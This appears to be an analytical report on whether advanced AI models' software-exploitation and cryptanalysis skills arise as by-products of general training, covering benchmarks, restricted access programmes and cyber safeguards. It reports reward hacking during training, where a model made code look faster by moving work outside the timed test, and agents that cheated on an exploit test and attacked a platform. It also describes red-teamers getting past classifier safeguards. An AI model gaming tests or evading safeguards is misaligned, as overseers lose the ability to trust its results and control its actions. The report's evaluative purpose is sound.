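The uneven improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a long attack fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose an exploit takes 30 independent steps and the model has a probability *p* of getting each one right. Its chance of success is

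*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*³⁰.

If the chance of success at each step is *p* = 0.84, the model succeeds overall about 0.5% of the time. At *p* = 0.99, it succeeds about 74% of the time. This example uses invented numbers and treats steps as independent, which real steps are not, but it shows how a general gain in reliability could produce a sudden jump in exploitation. Results on the AI Security Institute's first range show a similar pattern: Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps than Opus 4.6, but only Mythos Preview finished. Cutting errors from 16% to 1% is still a very large improvement, and its cause cannot be determined from this arithmetic.

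Anthropic's earlier work gives a better-documented reason for doubt. In October 2025, Anthropic described its models' existing hacking skills as "byproducts" of building useful assistants, but said it no longer wanted to rely on general progress to help defenders. A small team had therefore worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching vulnerabilities and at testing the security of simulated systems. The team avoided work that clearly favors attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

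It is unclear whether Mythos Preview benefited from similar work. It could have benefited indirectly, because its training data included text generated by other models, and Li, Kong and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's skill from questions about something else. If it did benefit, its skill at finding flaws would come partly from targeted training, and its skill at exploiting them could be a by-product of that defensive training rather than of ordinary coding. A developer could then avoid some of the danger by not training models for defensive security, though defenders would lose a useful tool.

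Outsiders cannot settle this while the training data are secret, but Anthropic could let external reviewers examine the list of reinforcement learning tasks without publishing it. It did something similar when it argued that human research, not help from AI, explained the model's general improvement, giving reviewers details that it considered too sensitive to publish. Reviewers would not learn what caused the skill, but they could find out whether the tasks included attacks.

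Even if training included no attack exercises, the pretraining text almost certainly included a lot of writing about security. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues also say the model mostly combined well-understood techniques, as most human hackers do. But Opus 4.6 had presumably learned from much of the same writing and could hardly write exploits, so the writing alone does not explain the improvement. The model probably needed both the security writing and better coding skills, as in the invented example of the security textbooks. If so, removing the security writing might prevent much of the improvement, even if the improvement was a by-product of better coding.

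In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, uberdavid offers a more specific hypothesis and describes it as informed speculation. During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward by exploiting a mistake in the test instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. uberdavid cites an example from the system card in which the model made a program look faster by moving its work outside the part that the test timed. Practicing this many times might teach a model to look for assumptions that a system's designers made and break them, which is also how people find vulnerabilities.

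The examples are equally consistent with the reverse explanation, that a model already good at spotting weaknesses will spot them in its own tests. A developer could distinguish the two explanations by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the loopholes repaired for only one copy, and comparing their exploit scores. If uberdavid is right, the skill is still a by-product, since nobody left the loopholes in to teach hacking. It would also be one of the easier by-products to reduce, because developers already want to fix faulty tests.

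uberdavid also argues that this training gave the model the persona of someone who breaks systems, and cites the research on emergent misalignment. That research is about what models tend to do, so it gives little reason to think that a persona would supply a missing ability.

In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) disputes that such skills arise by accident. Breunig was writing in August about a different case, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on a test of exploit writing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI companies had spent years making their models more persistent, more proactive, and better at using computers and coordinating with other agents. OpenAI's job advertisements describe this goal in almost the same words.

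The same point applies to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic lists "autonomy" among the improvements behind its hacking skill. But the hacking skill can still be a by-product, because training a model to be persistent differs from choosing data or rewards to make it a better hacker. Breunig's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that nobody could have expected the skill.

### Not aimed at, but foreseeable

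Anthropic had good reason to expect Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software, even if it did not aim for it. In October 2025, six months before announcing the model, Anthropic had observed that Claude's security skills grew as the model generally improved. In March 2026, it wrote that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long.

The March forecast is weaker evidence of foresight than the October statement, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24 and may already have seen the gap closing. Neither statement included a date or a number, and a jump from 2 working exploits to 181 between one model and the next was much harder to foresee than some improvement.

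Anthropic took some precautions because of the model's general progress, without waiting for a high hacking score. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. It worried that the model might damage internal systems, not that outsiders would misuse it.

Developers therefore have reason to test for a skill even if they did not try to train it, especially when that skill has grown in several earlier models.

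### Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, although its safety policy did not require the restriction. Instead, it offered the model to defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

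The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of misuse but did not automatically block suspicious requests, because a defender's work can look just like an attack. For instance, a defender may need to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious.

By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 such flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. When a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, many of its discoveries do not yet help defenders.

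In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model like Claude Mythos Preview. A week later, it publicly released a slightly stronger successor, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. It also gave trusted partners a less restricted version called Claude Mythos 5. In October, it moved Glasswing's members into a broader program with three levels of access for security professionals.

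Restricting access to a model works the same way whether the skill was deliberate or a by-product, but it doesn't limit other companies' models. Anthropic expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close to an early version of Mythos Preview. Beren gave a different reason to expect the skill to spread within about a year, which was that other developers could easily build the attack exercises that Beren believes Anthropic used.

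## Claude Opus 5, a model given no deliberate cyber training

Outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos Preview practiced attacks during its training, but Anthropic has been more definite about its cheaper Opus models. It tried to limit the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.7, and it says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 is far better at hacking than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

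These releases are a natural experiment, a comparison that wasn't designed as research but still rules out some causes. If neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had deliberate cyber training, such training can't explain why Opus 5 is better. But the models differ in many other ways, most of them secret, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of what it left out of their training.

### Training against the skill in Opus 4.7

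Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber skill, meaning that it tried to lower that skill without lowering others. This goes further than leaving cyber tasks out of training, and a developer would have no reason to do it unless it expected the skill to appear anyway.

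Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on a range of general tests, but Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summarized the two models' cyber skills as similar. That is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic's efforts worked, but measuring their effect would require a second version of Opus 4.7 trained the same way without them.

Anthropic's efforts certainly did not remove Opus 4.7's cyber skill. The best published figures for the model are in the system card that Anthropic issued for Opus 4.8 in May. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a rough description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, Opus 4.7 succeeded on 73.1% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 83.1%. The gap in exploitation was much larger. Opus 4.7 produced a full exploit in 1.2% of its attempts on the Firefox test, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.6 had also been good at finding flaws and bad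 at exploiting them, so this pattern doesn't show that Anthropic's efforts affected exploitation in particular.

Opus 4.8 was somewhat better than Opus 4.7. Its rate of full Firefox exploits rose to 8.8%, and the share of attempts in which it gained at least partial control of the program rose from 35.2% to 68.8%. On a broader test of finding and exploiting flaws, the two models were about equal. Anthropic later said that it had avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, which leaves open whether the company also kept trying to suppress the skill. If Anthropic stopped, part of the increase may be the suppressed skill returning, and only the rest would be a by-product of general progress.

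### Leaving cyber tasks out

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published the same day as the model's system card, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. It attributes the improvement to general capability, without the "likely" used in the system card.

Anthropic has published no experiment confirming the suggested cause, so that explanation remains tentative. The claim about training is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how it distinguished cyber tasks from ordinary programming exercises that involve security. It also did not mention the policy in the cyber section of Opus 4.8's system card.

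Neither statement is about pretraining text. Anthropic reports that it filtered the data for Opus 5 but does not report removing security material, so the model had probably read a great deal about how attacks work. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer withholds practice at cyber tasks, but not what would happen if the developer also removed security material from the pretraining text.

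Anthropic made the same statement about Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits in 250 attempts on the Firefox test, while Opus 5 produced 131. Avoiding cyber tasks in training evidently doesn't keep a model's hacking skill at any particular level, and the model's general capability seems to matter much more.

Sonnet 5 also suggests that general progress doesn't improve every cyber skill. According to Anthropic, it found flaws without guidance in 54.5% of targets on one test, up from 31.6% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a flaw from a description, its score fell from 65.2% to 52.7%, and it caused fewer crashes of any kind. The two skills sound closely related, and Anthropic gives no reason for the drop.

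### How much of the gap Opus 5 closed

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 make it possible to compare different parts of the skill. Mythos 5 provides a reference point, since it was the company's best model at hacking when Opus 5 came out. The comparison uses four tests, all of which Anthropic ran with its safeguards switched off:

- OSS-Fuzz is a newer version of the open-source test that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. The model starts from about 830 entry points in 228 projects and has to find a flaw at each one, then exploit it as fully as it can.
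- Firefox 147 is the test described earlier, in which the model tries to turn known crashes into exploits.
- ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told about the flaw and has to exploit it with the software's normal defenses switched on.
- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages. The simulated networks include security monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

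The share of the gap that Opus 5 closed is

share = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8).

On the Firefox test, for example, the share is (52.4 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8) = 43.6 / 79.6, or about 55%. A share of 0% would mean Opus 5 scored the same as Opus 4.8, and 100% would mean it scored the same as Mythos 5.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
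| OSS-Fuzz, any flaw found | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Anthropic has published two conflicting figures for Opus 4.8 in the first row. According to the Opus 5 system card, Opus 4.8 found flaws in 38.5% of targets, but according to the Mythos 5 card, it found them in 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody probably confused the success rate with the failure rate. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because Anthropic describes Sonnet 5, which found flaws in 54.5% of targets, as slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on this test.

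The choice hardly affects the share, which would be 99% with the lower figure, but it matters more for the size of the improvement. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 at finding flaws is 18 percentage points with the higher figure and 41 with the lower one.

The shares also depend on whether improvement is measured as a difference or a ratio. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 produced about 50 times as many full exploits as Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 produced a third more than Opus 5. Opus 5 closed 75% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 as measured by differences, and 91% as measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, a standard way to compare ratios. Using log odds makes little difference elsewhere, where the share becomes 96% for finding flaws, 56% for full Firefox exploits and 45% for CyScenarioBench.

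The last row is based on very few successes. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good at producing full exploits on OSS-Fuzz, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The CyScenarioBench result is also uncertain because it comes from only nine scenarios.

### Which parts of the skill come free

The table suggests that, without cyber training, general progress accounts for almost all of a model's skill at finding flaws, most of its skill at gaining partial control, and only part of its skill at building complete exploits. That fits the earlier argument that finding flaws is closer to everyday programming than exploiting them is. Older models show a similar pattern. When Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench, all of them could trigger the flaws they were given, but only Opus 4.6 and later models got any further.

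The near-perfect score for finding flaws is less impressive than it looks, because the test may no longer distinguish between the best models. Mythos Preview found flaws in 76.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. In September, Anthropic tested a successor, Mythos 5.1, which scored 78.7%. It was clearly better at exploitation, succeeding in 98.0% of its attempts on the Firefox test and producing 222 full exploits in 410 runs of ExploitBench, yet it found no more flaws than Opus 5. Flaws in the remaining targets may be too hard to find within the test's limits. If so, Opus 5 could be well behind Mythos 5 at finding subtler flaws without this test detecting the difference.

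Models can also learn exploitation without targeted training. Opus 5 produced 131 full exploits on the Firefox test, up from 22 for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, it passed an average of 10.14 of the 16 checkpoints on the way to a full exploit when the test prompted it to keep trying. Mythos Preview had averaged 9.90. On this demanding test, a model that Anthropic had kept away from cyber tasks therefore matched one it had considered too dangerous for general release less than four months earlier. Opus 5 still trailed Mythos Preview on the Firefox test, succeeding 52.4% of the time compared with 70.8%.

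This second result probably matters more to developers than the gap to Mythos 5. Leaving cyber tasks out of training may have kept Opus 5 from becoming an even better attacker, but it did not stop the model from reaching a dangerous level of skill.

### Why Mythos 5 is still better at exploitation

The remaining gap may exist because Mythos 5 had cyber training and Opus 5 did not. The strongest evidence for this is that the two models are about equally good at ordinary programming. On CursorBench, a test of coding, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of the best score of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. It also beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult technical tasks. If skill at exploitation came only from skill at programming, Opus 5 should have been about as good at it as Mythos 5.

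But it isn't known whether Mythos 5 had any cyber training. Anthropic describes the model's training data in the same general terms as Opus 5's, and doesn't say there or in the introduction to the cyber results whether the model trained on cyber tasks. The company singled out Opus 4.8 when it described its policy of avoiding cyber training. That may be a hint that the policy didn't apply to Mythos 5, but a weak one, because Opus 4.8 was the obvious model to mention as Opus 5's predecessor. If Mythos 5 had no cyber training either, the gap measures something other than the effect of that training.

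One possible explanation is model size. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but it charges half as much for Opus 5 as for Fable 5, so Opus 5 is probably smaller. A larger model may remember more of the specialist knowledge in its pretraining text, and exploiting vulnerabilities requires a lot of that knowledge.

Mythos 5 also seems better than Opus 5 at continuing to make progress on very long tasks. Mowshowitz points out that on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws to exploit, Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but falls behind with a six-hour limit. Mythos 5's advantage may not be specific to hacking, since Anthropic also considers it the stronger model for long, autonomous research in biology. Coding tests with shorter tasks could easily miss such a difference. One weakness of ExploitGym is that each model judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw,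 so the two models' successes had different judges.

The comparison also has a problem on Opus 5's side, because its training data included text generated by other models. Anthropic doesn't say which models wrote it or what it was about. If Mythos Preview or a similar model wrote some of it, Opus 5 may have picked up part of its skill from a model that was already good at hacking, much as the student models in Li, Kong and colleagues' distillation experiment picked up mathematics. That could have happened even if Anthropic avoided cyber tasks, as it says it did.

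This is only a possibility, since nothing public shows that Anthropic trained Opus 5 by a similar method or from a closely related teacher. Opus 4.8's data also included text from other models, so having such text does not by itself explain why Opus 5 is better. The difference would be the choice of teacher, which Anthropic could disclose without revealing much about how it trains its models.

Anthropic could settle most of this with an experiment much cheaper than training a new model. It could give one copy of Opus 5 a modest amount of extra training in exploitation and a second copy the same amount in ordinary programming. If the first copy caught up with Mythos 5 and the second did not, missing cyber training would seem to explain the gap. If neither improved much, size would be a better explanation. The result would be sensitive, because the experiment would create a model that is better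 at attacks and might show others how little training that takes.

### The cyber ranges show less of a gap

The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of both models on its cyber ranges. Its results, which Anthropic reproduces in the system cards, do not fit the pattern in the table. The institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had access.

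Opus 5 completed the company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. A newer range called "Doing Life" is similar but adds basic protections, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 got furthest, reaching step 22 of 23, but it completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model.

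Opus 5 again failed to finish the range that simulates an industrial site, but it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5. Mythos Preview remained the only model to have finished that range, even though its successor, Mythos 5, beats it on most of Anthropic's tests. Rankings from these ranges are not very stable.

The kinds of weaknesses that the ranges contain may explain some of the disagreement. The institute builds the ranges around problems common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get through by noticing these problems and combining them in the right order, without defeating the defenses of a modern browser. The ranges may therefore not require the step at which Opus 5 is weakest relative to Mythos 5.

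That explanation fits the Firefox results but not those from CyScenarioBench, which also tests multi-stage operations. Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap there. CyScenarioBench has monitoring that responds to the attacker, whereas the institute's ranges only record alarms, so Opus 5 may be worse at working around an active defense. Or one of the two results may be partly luck. It would be premature to conclude that models don't learn multi-stage operations from training on other things until someone runs both models many times on the same scenarios, with the defenses on and off.

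The range results strengthen the case that cyber skills can be a by-product of other training, because an outside body found that a model with no deliberate cyber training could usually take over a small company network from start to finish. The results also make it less likely that Anthropic's own tests give a complete picture of the danger, because Opus 5 looked clearly less capable than Mythos 5 on those tests.

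### Setting safeguards by measured skill

Although Anthropic had avoided cyber training for Opus 5, it did not treat the model as safer for that reason. It based the model's cyber safeguards on those of Fable 5 rather than those of Opus 4.8, explaining that Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5. For Sonnet 5, which was weaker than Opus 4.8, it kept the safeguards at about the earlier level. The company says it scales safeguards to what a model can do and to how much the model would help an attacker beyond what other widely used tools already provide.

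The formal risk categories in Anthropic's compliance framework also depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the skill. The lower category covers models that can help with known kinds of attack under human direction, and the higher one covers models that can run whole operations and develop new methods on their own. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower category but added protections because its scores were so high.

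The safeguards for Opus 5 work in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that needs little compute, checks the model's internal activity during every conversation for signs of harmful cyber work. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it and helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of forbidden requests and on automated attackers' attempts to get around it, with extra weight on long tasks. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

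Anthropic divides risky requests into three groups. It blocks work that is almost always malicious, such as writing a computer worm. It also blocks high-risk work with some legitimate uses, such as writing exploits, unless the user has special permission. The third group is work that is usually legitimate but could do harm, and the main example is looking for vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 allow this by default, but Fable 5 blocked it when it came out.

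For Opus 5, Anthropic split the third group. Any user may ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. The safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software to customers. Anthropic reasons that people who have the source code are more often its developers, while attackers more often have only the compiled program.

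This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it fits open-source software poorly because attackers can read the code too. Mowshowitz observes that the rule favors those who release only compiled programs. An attacker can ask Opus 5 to find flaws in an open-source library, and on Anthropic's main test it does this about as well as Mythos 5. The attacker would then need another way to write the exploit.

Anthropic seems to base its overall caution on a model's measured skill, but to choose which requests to block according to who it thinks would benefit. If skill were the only consideration, Anthropic would have restricted the search for flaws most tightly, because that is where Opus 5 came closest to Mythos 5. It allowed the search because it thought defenders would benefit more. In September it extended the same permission to Fable 5.1, which is considerably better at exploitation than Opus 5.

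Less blocking makes the model more useful for ordinary work. Anthropic expected the safeguards to interrupt users of Opus 5 about 85% less often than users of Fable 5. Mowshowitz notes that the share of tasks triggering the safeguards fell from 42% to 5% on one set of programming tasks. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which removes the blocks on work such as vulnerability research. Businesses can also get permission for penetration testing, in which they attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

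The safeguard classifiers reduce test scores far more than any known change to training has. With them on, Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and Sonnet 5 scored zero on all three tests that Anthropic repeated. Opus 4.7 still scored 73.1% on CyberGym after Anthropic tried to reduce the skill through training. But the classifiers only block access to the skill, so anyone who got around them, or stole the model and ran it without them, would have all of it.

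Getting around the safeguards is difficult but possible. The AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about attacks within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several steps of a malicious task, but not to finish a long one reliably. In a public competition against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks, and no method that worked across most tasks. In September, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a way around Opus 5's safeguards that it would rate as critical, but said it did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

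## Mathematical reasoning and codebreaking: the HAWK and AES results

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had also found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove where it came from. Hacking software mostly means finding programmers' mistakes, but finding these weaknesses took original mathematics. The result therefore bears on whether a dangerous skill can come from mathematical ability as well as coding ability.

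### Flaws in algorithms and flaws in software

A digital signature shows who a message came from and that nobody has altered it. The signer produces it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Browsers, for example, use signatures to confirm that a website is genuine. An attacker who works out the secret key can sign anything in the owner's name.

A block cipher keeps messages private by scrambling data in fixed-size blocks, using a key that the sender and receiver share. The most widely used one, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), works on blocks of 16 bytes. With a 128-bit key, it repeats nearly the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times.

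Either kind of algorithm can fail because of a mistake in the software that runs it, such as a missing check, and correcting the software solves the problem. Mythos Preview had already found mistakes like this in several major cryptographic libraries. But if the algorithm itself is weak, every program that runs it correctly is weak too. People then have to replace the algorithm everywhere, including in devices that may take years to update. Cryptographers therefore spend years trying to break proposed algorithms, work known as cryptanalysis, before anyone relies on them.

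Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength by the number of operations the best known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. Adding one to the exponent doubles the attacker's work.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signatures in use today. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review.

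HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK starts with a highly structured lattice and hides it with a transformation. An attacker has to recognize that the hidden lattice and the original are the same shape seen in different ways.

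In 2025 the cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice would make the attacker's problem about half as large. They did not know how to find one in HAWK, but Mythos Preview found one. According to *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), earlier work in this line had used only one symmetry of the number system on which HAWK is built, and the new attack uses a different one. The mathematics is ordinary algebraic number theory, and it becomes an attack only because the secrecy of HAWK's key depends on nobody being able to exploit such a symmetry.

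The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

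Anthropic estimates that recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, now takes 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴. The improvement is

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ = 67,108,864,

or about 67 million times. The technical paper has a table that prices only the main repeated step and starts from 2⁶², which gives a smaller factor of 2²⁴, about 17 million. Either way, the attack is now practical for this version. The Hacker News reports an expected time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If time grows in proportion to operations, 67 million times as much work would take the same server about 28,000 years.

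HAWK-256 was only a practice target for cryptanalysts. For the two versions meant for real use, Straznickas and Weis prove that the attack reduces the work needed from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸², still far too much for any attacker. The attack halves the size of the lattice problem, which matches Anthropic's description of it as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but the proven exponents fall by only 28% and 37%. A less rigorous estimate in the same paper puts the exponents at about 81 and 147, close to half their original values.

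No deployed system used HAWK, and the attack does not work against the other signature schemes in the competition. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling its key size would restore its security but make it too inefficient to compete.

Leiden University, the designers' university, gives a more modest account of the model's contribution. The model completed a line of research that people had started, but Van Gent believes that only "one modest step" was missing from the earlier work. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, thinks that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step. The university also notes that a human reached similar results later that week, though that person presumably already knew that an attack existed, which is a considerable hint.

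### Seven rounds of AES

The second result is about AES, one of the most studied ciphers, which NIST adopted in 2001. Nobody can break all ten rounds in practice, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos Preview improved the best seven-round attack of its kind, which dated from 2013.

In that attack, the attacker prepares an enormous table, guesses part of the key, and looks up the result to see whether the guess could be right. The model found a quantity that stays the same for all 256 possible values of one guessed byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte. The method, which the model called a Möbius Bridge, relies on the algebra behind AES's scrambling step. At first, computing the new quantity took so much work that it canceled the gain, but the model then found several ways to reduce that work.

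In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini estimate that the new method cuts the attack's running time from 2⁹⁹ operations to roughly 2⁹⁰, a speedup of 200 to 800 times depending on how they count. But the attacker must still get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. If the attacker trades some of the saved time for fewer messages, to minimize the largest of the three requirements (messages, time and memory), the improvement is only about 6.5 times. The attack is far from practical and does not affect the full cipher.

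Nobody can run an attack this large, so the evidence for it is indirect. Nasr and Carlini recovered all eight keys they tried in a miniature version of AES with 24-bit keys. On real seven-round AES, they recovered all 50 keys they tried, after giving the attack two shortcuts that depended on knowing the key. They also proved parts of the argument. The HAWK result is easier to trust because anyone with a large server can recover a key and use it to sign a message.

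Anthropic also reported a preliminary attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best published one needed 2⁸⁶ operations.

### CryptanalysisBench

Two successes chosen by the developer are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically with 191 algorithms, mostly losing candidates from four NIST competitions. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, including the two who wrote the AES paper.

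For each algorithm, the model gets the source code and a precise definition of a break, such as recovering the key or forging a message, and must write a program that carries out the attack. A separate computer environment holds the secrets and answers only permitted queries, and the benchmark reruns the program against new keys. Where a blind guess would be right half the time, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time.

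Tier 1 contains 49 algorithms with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 algorithms. The researchers found no published practical attack on these, except for four whose attacks are too slow for Tier 1. Models try these at full strength and in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains problems, including seven-round AES, whose only known attacks are too slow to run.

Fluri and colleagues gave each model two hours and two attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks that each model broke at least once.

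| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, full strength | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, medium | Tier 2, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 8.9% | 16.9% | 23.6% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 7.4% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 14.3% |

The full-strength column overstates the models' mathematical skill. The models broke 14 algorithms at full strength, but they broke ten of those through bugs in the supplied software and two through gaps in the written specification. Only the other two had flaws in the design itself. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover the full key of a cipher called SpoC, and Mythos 5 found an error in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI. As far as the researchers know, nobody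 had reported either flaw before.

Recall is a bigger worry in Tier 1, where the attacks are public. While attacking one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it "must work from first principles", so a model may present a remembered attack as its own. As a check, the researchers included AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. None of the six models tested reproduced that attack, but four found a simpler one that needs more data. The models can evidently work out some attacks for themselves, though they didn't reach the main new idea in the human researchers' attack.

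### Did the skill come from mathematics?

Anthropic presents its results alongside three recent successes in pure mathematics. Google's Gemini solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra. Anthropic writes that "these same capabilities" have applications in cryptography.

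The comparison is reasonable because the last two results were disproofs, which depend on finding a previously unknown mathematical object, and the HAWK attack likewise depended on finding a particular symmetry. But none of the three examples involves Mythos Preview, so they don't show that getting better at mathematics made that model better at codebreaking.

Anthropic's announcement also does not say whether the model was trained on cryptanalysis. In April, Carlini and colleagues denied explicitly training it for its attack skills, but they were writing about software, and it is unclear whether they would say the same about codebreaking. So not even the developer has said that the model's codebreaking skill is a by-product of other training. Training a model on cryptanalysis would be easy to set up. Fluri and colleagues point out that it is one of the few research-level tasks in which a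 computer can check success automatically, which also makes it suitable for reinforcement learning.

Comparisons between models give the claim some support. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, yet they broke 36 and 37 of the 49 Tier 1 algorithms. Sonnet 5 was also one of the two models that found the flaw in SpoC. Anthropic has not said whether "cyber tasks" includes cryptanalysis. If it does, these models learned to break ciphers without being deliberately trained to.

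It is also unclear which ordinary skill would produce codebreaking as a by-product. In Tier 1, the models mostly identified the same weaknesses but differed in whether they could write programs to exploit them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that broke only nine of the 49, repeatedly identified the right attack but could not implement it. The benchmark therefore seems to measure programming at least as much as mathematics. The HAWK and AES results are better evidence about mathematics, since both depended on a new idea. Experiments on small models make it plausible that mathematical training improves other reasoning, but no published experiment measures codebreaking with and without that training.

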